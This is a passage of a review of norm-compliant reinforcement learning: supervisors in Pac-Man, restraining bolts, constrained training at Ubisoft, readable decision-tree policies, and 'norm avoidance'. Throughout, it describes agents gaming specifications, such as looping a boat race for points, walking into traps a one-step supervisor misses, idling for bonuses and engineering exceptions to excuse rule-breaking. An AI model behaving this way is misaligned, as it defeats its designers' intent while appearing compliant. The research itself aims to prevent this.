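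The results also depended on the agent. In the first tests, from 2021, a hungry agent trained on only 100 games ate no ghosts in 100 games under the vegan norms. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that Pac-Man offers little scope for meaningful ethical norms.

### Learning the norm from examples

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea of forbidding Pac-Man to eat ghosts in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*. Their agent had to infer the norm from 100 demonstrations rather than being given it in writing. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) presumes that Pac-Man's behaviour in the 2018 paper counts as ethical only insofar as Pac-Man does not eat ghosts.

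The demonstrations came from a program that had learned to play with a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost. It made a random move 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward that a demonstrator seems to be pursuing. The estimate gave a large negative value to eating ghosts. They trained a cautious policy on this estimate and a second policy on the ordinary score.

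A third component, the orchestrator, chose which policy made each move. A weight between 0 and 1 set how much the demonstrated behaviour mattered compared with the score. With the weight at 0.215 or below, the agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none, so a designer who set the weight slightly too low would get almost no restriction. At moderate values above this threshold, the orchestrator used the cautious policy whenever a ghost was scared and the scoring policy the rest of the time.

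Over 100 games, the scoring policy alone averaged 1,675.86 points. The cautious policy alone averaged 1,268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game, about the same as the supervised agents. The supervisor's main advantage is therefore that its norms are easy to change. Its designer can permit eating orange ghosts by deleting one rule, whereas Noothigattu and colleagues would need new demonstrations and more training.

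### Ranking the norms

Hatschka and colleagues built another supervisor with answer-set programming, in which the designer describes a problem and a solver finds the best solutions. They write each norm as a weak constraint, which a solution may break for a penalty, and give it a level and a weight. The solver first minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level, then does the same at each lower level. In the dinner example, helping the child is at level 3 and meeting the friend is at level 2, so no number of dinner appointments could outweigh the emergency. At the same level, several small obligations can together outweigh a larger one.

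In 1,000 vegan games, their new supervisor allowed the agent to eat 31 ghosts, compared with 43 for the original. This difference could be due to chance. For the vegetarian norms, they report 0.001 blue ghosts eaten per game, compared with 0.01 for the original, but the original's figure comes from the early test of 100 games. In the later test of 1,000 games, the original supervisor's agent ate no blue ghosts. The new version ran faster, averaging 6.7 seconds on the vegan games, compared with 10.1 for the original.

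They also tested a more complicated set of norms, under which Pac-Man must never eat the blue ghost, must not eat the orange one unless it has already eaten a ghost, and must stop for one move after eating either. The first norm takes priority. Over 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate 2 blue ghosts and 43 orange ones and won 89.9 per cent of the time, so the extra norms did little harm to its play.

### Positions where every move is a violation

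Most of the remaining violations occurred because Pac-Man had no permitted move. Neufeld and colleagues prove that this can happen in the vegan game only when Pac-Man is in a cell with two exits and a scared ghost near each, or in a dead end with a scared ghost near the only exit. If a cell has three or more exits, two ghosts cannot block them all. Stopping does not help, because a ghost could walk into Pac-Man and be eaten.

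Pac-Man can enter such a trap without breaking a norm. The supervisor checks only whether the next move could result in eating a ghost, so it lets Pac-Man walk into a corridor even if the ghosts are about to close both ends. By the time it detects a possible violation, it can only choose the least bad move.

The invented boat race shows how an agent could exploit this. Under the checkpoint rule, a supervisor that looks one move ahead would let the boat enter the narrow channel for a second loop, because entering it does not hit anything. Seven steps later, the boat can only move forward into the target. The supervisor records a violation and lets the boat through, and the boat earns 3 points. It can repeat this forever for a return of 35.8, the same as with no supervisor. The shield prevented this by blocking the entrance to the channel.

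The designer can forbid the player from approaching known traps. After the early vegetarian test, in which Pac-Man ate one blue ghost, Neufeld and colleagues used the violation reports to identify four dangerous places in the maze and forbade Pac-Man from entering them when a ghost was near. Pac-Man then ate no blue ghosts in 100 games. This is weak evidence that the new norm helped, because Pac-Man also ate none in a later test of 1,000 games without that norm.

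Broader precautions made Pac-Man much worse at the game. One version forbade entering the cells with power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become scared. Pac-Man ate no ghosts but won only 13.9 per cent of games. A stricter version closed off whole regions around the power pellets, including food that Pac-Man needed to win, and Pac-Man lost every game. Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons for the first version's poor results. The closed cells created new dead ends where ordinary ghosts could catch Pac-Man. The policy also did not account for the closures, so it kept trying to enter those cells. When the supervisor blocked the move, the next best move was sometimes to stop, and Pac-Man could stay stuck until a ghost arrived.

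Neufeld and colleagues also tested the permission to eat any ghost after the first. In 1,000 games, Pac-Man violated the norm 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. With a narrower permission, covering only ghosts of the colour it had already eaten, it committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts. They think the extra points influenced the agent's learning and led it into more positions where it had to eat a ghost. This is plausible, but the ordinary vegan game had up to 43 violations, so the increase is small enough that it could be due to chance. They suggest withholding the reward for anything that results from a violation, which would also remove the boat's incentive to enter the channel a second time.

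### Training the agent on the supervisor's judgements

If the agent learns which moves break norms, it can plan to avoid traps. Neufeld therefore used the supervisor during training to penalize violations. The agent receives −1 whenever the prover can show that the chosen move is forbidden, and 0 otherwise. It estimates its future score and future penalties separately, so it can learn that a move is bad even if the unavoidable violation it leads to is ten steps away.

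Neufeld tried two ways of combining the estimates. One adds them, with a weight on the penalties. The other keeps only the moves with the lowest expected penalties and picks the one with the highest expected score. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not affect which policies are most compliant, since changing it multiplies every policy's total penalty by the same number. But the first method still needs a large enough weight. In the boat race, looping forever would remain the best policy if each violation subtracted less than about 1.9 points.

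The norms in this experiment required Pac-Man to be "benevolent". They specified that eating a person is not benevolent and that a blue ghost counts as a person. Together, these norms forbid Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost, but the supervisor has to derive this prohibition in several steps.

In a small maze with one ghost, the agents trained for 9,000 games, and both ways of combining the estimates produced the same results. In the larger maze, where the norms protected both ghosts, training lasted 300 games. The figures for norm training there come from the weighted method, and each test lasted 1,000 games:

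| Trained on | Supervisor during play | Small maze: games won | Small maze: ghosts per game | Large maze: games won | Large maze: ghosts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | No | 68.5% | 0.851 | 90.8% | 1.669 |
| Score and norms | No | 82.0% | 0.142 | 91.9% | 0.034 |
| Score | Yes | 46.6% | 0.0 | 91.1% | 0.043 |
| Score and norms | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 | 90.4% | 0.021 |

In the small maze, supervision alone stopped Pac-Man from eating ghosts but reduced its average score from 442 to 25. With training alone, Pac-Man ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. With both, it ate one ghost and won more often than in any other condition. It ate that ghost by an accident of timing, reaching a power pellet just as the two collided. In the large maze, the combination again led to the fewest violations.

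The method that puts norms strictly first failed in the large maze. Pac-Man stayed at its starting position, where it could not eat a ghost. When Neufeld permitted eating the blue ghost but not the orange one, the agent continued to avoid both because its description of the game did not distinguish their colours. After Neufeld added the colours, the agent ate an average of 0.813 blue ghosts per game but still ate 20 orange ones in 1,000 games.

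A fixed penalty also treats all forbidden moves alike. If fences are forbidden but any fence that is built must be white, the agent cannot learn that a white fence is better than a red one. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) later addressed such contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another norm has been broken, with rules that adjust the reward according to the history of play.

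### Advisers that argue about the norms

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, also trains the agent on judgements about norms, but several advisers contribute to each judgement. Each adviser represents a party with an interest in the agent's behaviour, such as a taxi company or the police. Each adviser has a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others.

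Suppose a self-driving taxi has stopped on a city street beside an almost empty car park, and a norm forbids stopping on the road. The company's adviser attacks the norm by arguing that the vehicle is a taxi. The police adviser attacks that argument by pointing out the parking space nearby. The program accepts every argument that no other argument attacks, rejects the arguments that those attack, and repeats this with the remaining arguments until nothing changes. Here it accepts the parking argument and rejects the taxi exception, so the norm applies and the taxi receives a penalty of −1.

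As in Neufeld's second method, the agent first keeps the moves with the fewest expected violations and then chooses the one with the highest expected reward. In Alcaraz's example, a taxi would earn 100 points for stopping on the road to collect a passenger and 80 for driving at 70 km/h, but each breaks a norm. It would earn 60 for driving at 50 km/h and 40 for driving at 30 km/h, and neither breaks a norm, so it drives at 50 km/h.

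The experiments used a taxi on a 10 × 10 grid, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi had learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of a possible 79 points. It lost the other two because it could not predict exactly when morning would turn into day, which affected whether it was allowed to stop on the road.

A second version removed the penalty for waiting before the taxi picked up a passenger. The taxi then reached the best possible score of 140.5 without a violation by waiting until evening, when an exception for late journeys allowed it to speed. In another test, an agent that was allowed one violation took a short cut across the pavement for a higher reward, while the strict version did not.

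Alcaraz compared only variants of this architecture, so the results do not show whether it works better than Neufeld's. The designer can remove the advisers after training to protect the parties' private information. After that, no supervisor checks the taxi's moves, although in Neufeld's experiments agents trained on the norms committed fewer violations when the supervisor stayed in place.

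## What happens when the rule is built into the learner?

Shields, blockers and supervisors correct an agent's moves from outside, so the agent may not learn to avoid a forbidden move and may make it once the correction stops. A designer can instead try to train the agent to follow the rule without correction. Researchers have tried adding the rule to the reward, limiting how often the agent may break it, and giving the agent a policy simple enough for a person to read and edit.

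### Rewarding the agent for following a rule

In the Star Wars films, a restraining bolt is a device that keeps a droid obedient. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, borrowed the name for a rule over the history of play that adds reward when the agent satisfies it. The bolt does not block any moves. It works in four steps:

1. The designer writes a rule in a version of temporal logic for runs that end, and chooses a reward r for satisfying it.
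2. An algorithm translates the rule into an automaton, much like the safety automaton in a shield.
3. At each step of play, the automaton changes state according to what has just happened, and the agent receives the new state as an extra input.
4. The agent receives r, on top of the game's own reward, whenever the run so far satisfies the rule.

The third step is needed for the same reason that a shielded agent may need to see the shield's memory.

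The agent does not need to observe everything the rule mentions. In one of the paper's examples, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party, and the rule forbids serving alcohol to minors. The robot cannot perceive ages, but the bolt can, and it passes only the state of the automaton to the robot.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent with a bolt faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which each state combines what the agent observes with the state of each automaton. Standard learning algorithms can therefore find the best policy. The proof assumes that the features only the bolt observes would not help to predict the next step. This assumption does not strictly hold in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to remove bricks, because the ball's next bounce depends on which bricks remain. The agent in their experiments still learned the task, even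 though it could not see the bricks.

Unlike a shield, a bolt needs no model of the game. It can also reward "eventually finish the race", which a shield cannot enforce. The experiments covered several rules:

| Game | Rule | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, with a paddle that can shoot | Clear the columns of bricks from left to right | 5 minutes |
| Breakout, with an ordinary paddle | The same | 1 hour |
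| Sapientino, a children's robot game | Visit two cells of each colour, in a set order of colours | 3 minutes |
| Sapientino, with a robot that has to turn | Visit all three cells of each colour, in the same order | 1 hour |
| Cocktail party | One drink and one snack each, and no alcohol for minors | 3 minutes |

The agents learned to follow the rule in every case, but the researchers had chosen the time limits to ensure this. The tests also gave the agents little reason to break the rules. In Breakout, a brick earns the same reward whatever order the bricks are hit in, so breaking the rule might at most have saved the agent some time.

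As a further safeguard, the experiments ended an episode as soon as the agent could no longer satisfy the rule. In the invented boat race, this alone would remove the exploit. If the game ended at the second hit on the target, looping would earn 5.3 points after discounting, compared with 13.4 for finishing at once.

De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that an agent will satisfy the rule during or after training, partly because a designer can write a rule that the agent cannot satisfy. Checking the final policy would require a model of how the agent's moves affect the features in the rule, the kind of model the bolt was meant to avoid.

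A restraining bolt also depends on accurate observations. *Perfect Observability is a Myth* (Verma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) used classifiers to estimate from images whether each feature was present, and the agent lost some reward when a classifier was unsure. In a small grid world, agents followed all four rules tested. One rule let the agent visit either of two corners, and the agent chose the corner that the classifier recognised more reliably. In Breakout, an agent meant to clear the left-hand column failed to learn the game at all after 2.8 million frames.

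### When the bonus is worth more than the game

Rewarding compliance can give the agent a new way to game its specification. In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues found that agents with restraining bolts, which give a bonus for following a rule, got stuck in cycles. A rule such as "if you are at a tree, do not cut wood" is satisfied at every step where the agent is not at a tree. The agent therefore earns the bonus for doing nothing and can earn more by making the game last longer.

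In one example, a merchant gathers wood and ore to sell at a market, and a norm forbids cutting wood. The bolt gives a reward of r for every step without a violation. The merchant can obey the norm and go to market, cut the wood anyway, or stay in an area full of bandits, trying and failing to escape until the game ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, r has to be above 103.1 to make obeying better than cutting wood, but below 60.0 to make going to market better than staying with the bandits, so no value of r does both.

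The boat race has the same problem. Suppose the bolt pays r at every step until the boat breaks the checkpoint rule by hitting the target a second time before the next checkpoint. With the discount factor of 0.99 used before, the main policies are worth:

| Policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Loop for ever | 35.8 + 13.9r |
| Loop once, then finish | 15.1 + 37.9r |
| Loop once, then stay at the start | 2.8 + 99r |

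Finishing beats looping forever only if r is above about 0.86, and it beats staying at the start only if r is below about 0.20. If r is less than 0.39, the best policy is to loop forever. If r is greater, the best policy is to loop once and then stay at the start, collecting its bonus.

The designer could avoid this by giving the bonus once, when the boat finishes without having broken the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues allow for rewards at the end of an episode. The bonus would have to exceed about 34 points, which raises the total reward for finishing to the 54 points calculated earlier.

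### Charging for violations

Neufeld and colleagues instead made the bolt subtract reward when the agent violates a norm and do nothing otherwise. An agent at a safe distance from any tree then gains nothing by waiting.

An ordinary automaton that has recorded a violation never leaves that state, so the agent would be penalized at every later step whatever it did. The normative version resets the automaton after a violation, so the agent is penalized only once for each new one. To permit an exception, the designer adds a second rule whose reward exactly cancels the penalty.

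They tested three sets of norms in a larger version of the merchant game, training the agent for 5,000 episodes on each:

| Norms | Penalties | What the merchant did |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid dangerous areas, but surrender your goods if attacked in one | 5 for entering, 120 for not surrendering | Surrendered in the first area, which it could not avoid, and went round the second |
| Do not cut wood, unless you have none | 100, cancelled if the merchant has no wood | Cut wood once |
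| Reach the market before sunset | 50 | Took a shorter, less profitable route |

These tests are harder than clearing bricks in order, because the merchant gave up resources to comply. The first test also shows that the bolt can handle a contrary-to-duty obligation, here the duty to surrender. But Neufeld and colleagues present one route for each set of norms on one small map, and they found the penalty sizes by trial and error.

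In their next paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) try to remove the trial and error by treating each norm as a separate objective instead of adding all the penalties to one reward. The designer can then rank the norms. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the earlier bolts' hand-tuned penalties made such rankings hard to enforce, and that every change to a norm required retraining. The evidence for the new version also comes from case studies.

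### How large does a penalty have to be?

Suppose the designer of the boat race subtracts p points for every hit on the target in the loop. Each loop now earns 3 − p points instead of 3, so looping for ever is worth 11.94 × (3 − p). Finishing is still worth 13.4. The boat therefore prefers to finish only if

11.94 × (3 − p) < 13.4, which means p > 1.88.

If the penalty is 1.8 points, the best policy still loops forever and the rule only lowers its score, but if the penalty is 1.9, the best policy goes straight to the finish. The threshold is the same if the penalty applies only from the second hit, because the boat faces the same choice each time it returns to the start.

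A designer who knew all the numbers could calculate this threshold, but it changes with details that designers often do not know:

| Change to the race | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 |
| The boat takes 60 steps to finish instead of 40 | 2.1 |
| The discount factor is 0.999 | 2.8 |
| The boat reaches the finish in only one attempt in ten | 2.9 |
| The target is worth 5 points | 3.9 |

The fourth row matters most during training. A penalty of 2 points is enough to make finishing better than looping for a skilled boat, but a beginner that rarely reaches the finish still does better by looping. It may never get the practice it needs to become skilled.

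The designer could choose a huge penalty to be safe, but the agent may then do best by avoiding the task altogether. Suppose a racing boat has a one-in-five chance of hitting the target by accident in its first eight steps. If the penalty is more than about 75 points, the best policy is to stay at the start. A large penalty may not be reliable either, since the penalised Atari agents described earlier kept returning to forbidden moves as their networks forgot the punishment.

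Choosing penalty sizes becomes much harder when an agent must follow several rules at once. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) trained agents to reach a goal in a small arena and tried seven penalty sizes for each unwanted behaviour. When the only rule was to keep looking at a marker, every size produced an agent that complied, and many also did well at the task. When the agents also had to stay out of lava, only 2 of the 49 combinations of penalties worked. With a third rule, against running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations worked.

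### Letting the penalty adjust itself

Roy and colleagues did this work at the research lab of Ubisoft, a video game company that wanted computer-controlled characters to behave believably. Ubisoft gives an example from its combat game *For Honor*, in which an agent learned to run away and then ambush its opponent. The tactic exploited a weakness in the opponent's program, but the designer did not want the character to fight that way.

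Their alternative to hand-tuned penalties is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the designer sets a limit on each unwanted behaviour and leaves the score alone. With one limit, the agent's problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the usual return, C(π) measures how often the agent shows the unwanted behaviour and d is the limit. Roy and colleagues measure C as a share of time steps. A designer who wants a character to jump occasionally but not constantly can set d to 10 per cent, which is much easier to choose than a number of points per jump.

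To solve the problem, the learning algorithm introduces a penalty λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and trains the agent on

reward − λ × (1 if the agent is showing the unwanted behaviour, otherwise 0).

After each batch of play, the algorithm compares the measured rate with the limit and updates the penalty:

new λ = old λ + step size × (C − d), or 0 if this is negative.

The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below it.

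Suppose the rule in the boat race is that the boat may hit the target on at most 1 per cent of steps. The penalty λ starts at 0, and the boat loops, hitting the target on 12.5 per cent of steps. With a step size of 0.1, λ grows by 0.0115 per update and passes 1.88 after about 164 updates, at which point the boat switches to finishing the race. The algorithm finds the right penalty without being given the value of the target or the length of the course, but the boat breaks the rule throughout the search.

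Training also pushes the boat to use its whole allowance. Once it stops hitting the target, λ falls slowly until looping is worthwhile again. If the algorithm measures the rate with the same discounting as the reward, one of the best policies within the limit loops for ever in about 8 per cent of races and goes straight to the finish in the rest. A limit on the average rate is therefore poorly suited to behaviour that should never happen. A limit of zero would remove the allowance, but the penalty could then only rise, and an agent that still made occasional random moves would push it up indefinitely.

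### Five limits in a Ubisoft test arena

Roy and colleagues tested the method in the arena and in a much larger open world with buildings, uneven ground and jump pads. They set these limits:

| Unwanted behaviour | Limit in the arena | Limit in the open world |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | 10% of steps | 10% of steps |
| Being off the ground | 40% of steps | 40% of steps |
| Standing in lava | 1% of steps | 0.1% of steps |
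| Having too little energy | 1% of steps | 1% of steps |
| Moving too fast | 1% of steps | No limit |

An agent trained without the five limits quickly learned to reach the goal in the arena but exceeded all of them. When the researchers imposed one limit at a time, the agent met it and still learned the task, though avoiding lava slowed it down. When they imposed all five together, it met every limit but failed the task completely. Any attempt to get better at reaching the goal would have exceeded some limit, so the agent settled into harmless behaviour instead.

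Roy and colleagues addressed this by also requiring the agent to reach the goal in at least 99 per cent of episodes. The agent could then exceed some limits while it learned the task, but by the end of training it met all five and reached the goal. It learned even faster when the multiplier for the success requirement could also increase the weight of the ordinary reward, which included small rewards for getting closer to the goal.

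They also had to stop the penalties from growing without bound. In one test, they gave the agent an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. With ordinary multipliers, the penalty kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when they scaled the multipliers so that all the weights, including the one on the main reward, added up to 1.

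In the open world, the agent met its four limits and learned the task, but training took up to 50 million steps, compared with 10 million for the full set of rules in the arena. The required success rate was also lower, at 80 per cent of episodes.

This is better evidence about specification gaming than the tests of restraining bolts, because some of the rules made the goal harder to reach. The clearest example is the rule against entering the lava, which the agent followed even though it was optimising for speed and success. The arena results come from five training runs, with ten test episodes at each check, so they give only a rough idea of whether the agent reached 99 per cent. The limits apply only to what the program detects. For example, "looking at the marker" meant having the marker within a fixed angle in front of the agent, which is not quite the same as moving its gaze naturally.

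### A policy that people can read

Penalties and limits both require the designer to know what the agent is doing wrong. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that could help a designer find out. Most game-playing agents turn the screen image into a move through a neural network that nobody can read. These agents use three stages that people can inspect:

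1. A program lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size.
2. Fixed formulas calculate relations between the objects, such as the distance between the player and the ball.
3. A decision tree picks the move by asking a series of questions about these numbers.

For example, the tree for a skiing game chooses "right" in one position because the skier is more than 15 pixels from the left-hand flag. The researchers first train a small neural network for the third stage and then convert it into a tree. The tree itself plays the game, so the questions a person reads in it are the ones that determine the move.

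Across nine Atari games, these agents scored about as well as ordinary deep learning agents, or better. But they had an advantage, because their first stage read the objects from the game's memory instead of the screen. When the researchers simulated detection errors in a neural network version of the agents, performance fell noticeably only in Kangaroo.

### What the trees showed in Pong and Kangaroo

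In Pong, the tree chose moves by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the computer opponent follows the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are 99.6 per cent correlated. No one had reported this shortcut before, although Pong is one of the most widely studied games in the field.

Delfosse and colleagues confirmed it by making the opponent invisible while it continued to play. Both the readable agents and ordinary deep learning agents dropped to the level of random play. A common method of explaining neural networks, which highlights the parts of the screen that influence a decision, had not revealed the problem because it marked the ball and both paddles as important, as one would expect from sensible play.

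To fix the problem, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. The new agent played well whether the opponent was visible or not, and it scored 17.5 on average in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 for the original agent. The original agent had learned a shortcut that failed when the game changed, like the CoinRun agent that ran to the right. This was not specification gaming, since the agent won points as intended.

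Kangaroo is a clearer case of specification gaming. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. But she also scores points for punching monkeys, and according to Delfosse and colleagues this earns more in total than climbing. The agents learned to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys.

Here the researchers changed the reward, adding a bonus for moving along each floor in the right direction and for climbing. The agents with this bonus completed the level, which neither the deep learning agents nor the unmodified readable agents did. They also averaged 4,050 points, compared with 2,777 for the unmodified readable agents. So the unmodified agents had not found the highest-scoring way to play, and the experiment does not show whether the bonus would hold back an agent that had found it.

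An agent can also game the corrective reward, as happened in Skiing. The game gives a large reward at the end for passing between pairs of flags, which makes it hard for an agent to learn which moves earned it. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, where it could collect the reward at every step. They then added a reward for speed, and the agent's average score rose to −6,530. The human score was −4,336, and agents without the extra rewards scored about −23,000.

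Removing an object worked in Pong because the ball gave the agent the same information as the opponent's paddle, and the score already favoured good play. It would not work in the boat race, because a boat that no longer had the target in its list of objects could still use its own position to learn to steer round the loop, and looping would still be worth 35.8. Reading the policy would reveal the loop, but the designer would need to change the reward or restrict the moves to stop it.

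### Testing agents on altered games

The invisible opponent in Pong suggested a more general test, which is to train an agent on the normal game and then see how it plays an altered version. *HackAtari* (2024) provided 50 such variations on 16 Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) expanded the collection to more than 224 variations on over 33 games.

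Most of the variations make the game easier. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. A variation of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw. If an agent does worse when the game gets easier, it probably relied on something other than the skill its designers wanted.

Blüml and colleagues tested several kinds of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games, and every kind did significantly worse than on the originals. The readable agents' scores fell the least, by 20 per cent overall. In a closer comparison on 15 games, their scores fell by less than 30 per cent on nine of them. Changes of colour hardly affected agents that worked from lists of objects, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops.

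About 130 people played the same 15 games, each practising on one original game before trying its variation. They improved in 13 of the games but did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. This supports the claim that most of the variations are easier, though only for players who can adapt. Each agent had trained on a single game and could not learn during the test.

Such tests help designers find shortcuts without reading the policy or knowing in advance what the shortcut is. They are less useful for finding specification gaming. A boat that loops for points would keep looping if the targets changed colour, and its score would not fall. To detect the loop, the designer would have to measure something other than the score, such as whether the boat finished the race.

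### Guarantees, training and what the designer has to know

The three approaches differ in what they promise and what they require:

| Approach | Guarantee | Behaviour during training | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or penalty | The best policy maximises the combined reward, which may still mean breaking the rule | Breaks the rule until it learns that this does not pay | The rule, how to detect a violation, and how large the penalty must be |
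| Constrained training | The average rate stays within the limit, if training succeeds | Breaks the rule while the penalty rises | How to detect each behaviour, and an acceptable rate |
| Readable policy | None, but a person can check the policy before using it | Unrestricted, apart from any objects or moves the designer removes | Which objects and relations matter, and what good play looks like |

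None of these methods prevents violations as reliably as a shield, which blocks every violation from the first move of training as long as its model of the game is correct. They are therefore poor choices when a single violation during training would do real harm. In a simulator, where early violations do no harm, their advantage is that they need no model and let the agent plan its whole route around the rule. The Pac-Man agent could not do this when a supervisor checked only its next move.

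An agent may still need extra equipment during play even when the rule is built into the learner. An agent trained with a restraining bolt needs the state of the automaton as an input for as long as it plays, so something still has to monitor the game. The agents in Ubisoft's arena also received a running count of how often they had shown each behaviour in the current episode. This count helps an agent keep within a limit, but it could also help the agent work out how many more violations it can commit before reaching that limit.

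For a known exploit such as the boat's loop, constrained training seems the best of the three because it adjusts the size of the penalty automatically. The designer should still set a low limit and check individual races as well as the average. Penalties and limits can't prevent an exploit that nobody has noticed, because someone has to define the behaviour first. Of the three, only a readable policy can reveal such an exploit, and only if the game is simple enough to describe. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their lists of objects cannot yet represent the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

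## Can an agent obey a rule and still defeat its purpose?

In the invented boat race, the checkpoint rule forbids the boat from hitting the target twice before it reaches the next checkpoint. When a shield enforced this rule, the best policy finished the race, but only if we assume that the boat would not turn back after the checkpoint.

Suppose the checkpoint is two steps down the course. The boat can cross it, return to the start and go round the 8-step loop. This takes 12 steps and earns 3 points, and because the boat has just crossed a checkpoint, the hit is allowed. If it does this forever, the policy is worth

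3 × 0.99¹² / (1 − 0.99¹²) ≈ 23.4,

compared with 13.4 for finishing at once and 15.1 for looping once and then finishing. The boat can get 24.4 by going round the loop once before it first crosses the line. It never breaks the rule, so the shield never blocks it and a penalty for violations never costs it anything. The shield does exactly what its proof promises, and the boat never finishes.

The rule still helps a little, because it lowers the prize needed to make finishing the best policy from 54 points to about 35. The boat would also finish if the checkpoint were seven or more steps from the start, because shuttling back and forth would then take too long to be worthwhile. A designer who happened to put the checkpoint there might never learn that the rule had a gap.

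### Exceptions that the agent creates

Many gaps between a rule and its purpose involve exceptions. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term norm avoidance for following the formal rules of a norm while exploiting loopholes to get round its purpose. Alcaraz gives a human example in his 2026 thesis. Dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because owning a dog gave people a permitted reason to go outside. Adopting a dog for this reason broke no rule, but the exception was only meant to let owners walk their dogs.

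Alcaraz's example from games is a version of Pac-Man in which the player may not eat ghosts, except for an adjacent orange ghost in self-defence. Eating a ghost earns extra points, so Pac-Man gains by walking up to orange ghosts and creating the danger that excuses eating them. A supervisor that only removes forbidden moves would not prevent this, because walking towards a ghost is not forbidden. Alcaraz uses the example to explain the incentive and does not report an experiment on it, but his simulated taxi did something similar when it waited until evening so that it would be allowed to speed.

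To define norm avoidance, Alcaraz separates violation from non-compliance. An agent fails to comply whenever it does what a norm forbids, but this is a violation only if no exception applies at the time. Norm avoidance is non-compliance under an exception when the agent lacks a good excuse. He describes two acceptable excuses:

- Something outside the agent's control caused the exception, and the agent has no way to reach its goal while complying.
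- The exception arose while the agent was pursuing one of its goals by a fully compliant route, and no other compliant route would have kept the norm in force.

The formal definition is stricter than this. It classes a move as norm avoidance if "at least one" of these conditions fails, so an agent would have to meet both to be excused. But the conditions describe different situations, with the exception caused by the outside world in one and by the agent's own route in the other. Read literally, the definition would class a car as avoiding the norm if it drives on the pavement because the road is blocked and there is no other way through, although Alcaraz counts this as correct behaviour in his tests. The definition makes more sense if a move is norm avoidance only when both conditions fail.

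### Who caused the exception?

A learning agent needs a way to tell whether it caused an exception itself. Alcaraz has it learn an estimate, Q_D(s, a), of whether an exception will arise after it takes action a in state s. The estimate is 0 if it expects no exception and −1 if it is certain of one. The agent is responsible for the exception if it chooses a when some other available action x satisfies

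Q_D(s, x) > Q_D(s, a).

The agent is responsible for an exception if it could have made the exception less likely and did not. It remembers this for the rest of the game. For example, Pac-Man is responsible for ending up beside an orange ghost if it could have moved away, but not if ghosts cornered it and every move left it equally likely to end up there.

The estimate records the worst value expected along a path instead of adding up the values at each step. An exception can last for many steps, so a sum would make an agent seem more responsible just for taking a longer route.

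This test is easy to compute but harsh. It ignores the agent's reasons, so Pac-Man would be responsible for the exception even if it approached the ghost only to reach some food. If ghosts move at random, almost every move slightly changes the chance of meeting one, so only the most cautious move would avoid responsibility. Alcaraz acknowledges that other definitions of responsibility may be more relevant, for instance in law.

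The agent then chooses its moves by a strict order of priorities:

1. Keep the moves with the fewest expected violations.
2. Of these, keep the ones that make the least use of exceptions the agent caused.
3. Of these, pick the one with the highest expected reward.

Suppose Pac-Man can approach an orange ghost and expects to earn 200 points by eating it, or walk away and earn 10 points from a food pellet. Neither choice involves a violation, so an agent that considered only violations and reward would approach the ghost. The second step removes the option to approach, so Pac-Man walks away.

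Alcaraz calls this method Lex, short for lexicographic, because it applies the criteria in order, as a dictionary sorts words letter by letter. He proposes two extensions that also require the designer to label the agent's goals. Lex-C adds two criteria before reward, so that the agent first tries to reach as many goals as possible and then to do so in the most compliant way. Lex-O also forgives the agent for using an exception that it caused while pursuing a goal by a route it expected to be fully compliant.

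### Six small tests

Alcaraz tested the methods on six cases based on cars, trams and home energy systems:

| Case | Correct behaviour | What the reward-maximising policy did | Which methods were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked. It is blocked, and there is no other route. | Use the pavement | Used the pavement | All three |
| The same, but there is a longer route. | Take the longer route | Used the pavement | Lex-C, Lex-O |
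| A home may buy energy from the national grid only if it is short after drawing on a shared pool. It could draw too little on purpose, then buy cheap energy to store. | Draw the full amount and buy nothing | Drew the full amount and bought energy anyway | All three |
| The same, but the home can also run short by giving energy to its neighbours, which is a second goal. | Give energy away, then buy some | Drew the full amount and bought energy anyway | Lex-O |
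| A tram may speed only if it is late. It could wait for extra passengers, then speed. | Leave on time | Waited, then sped | All three |
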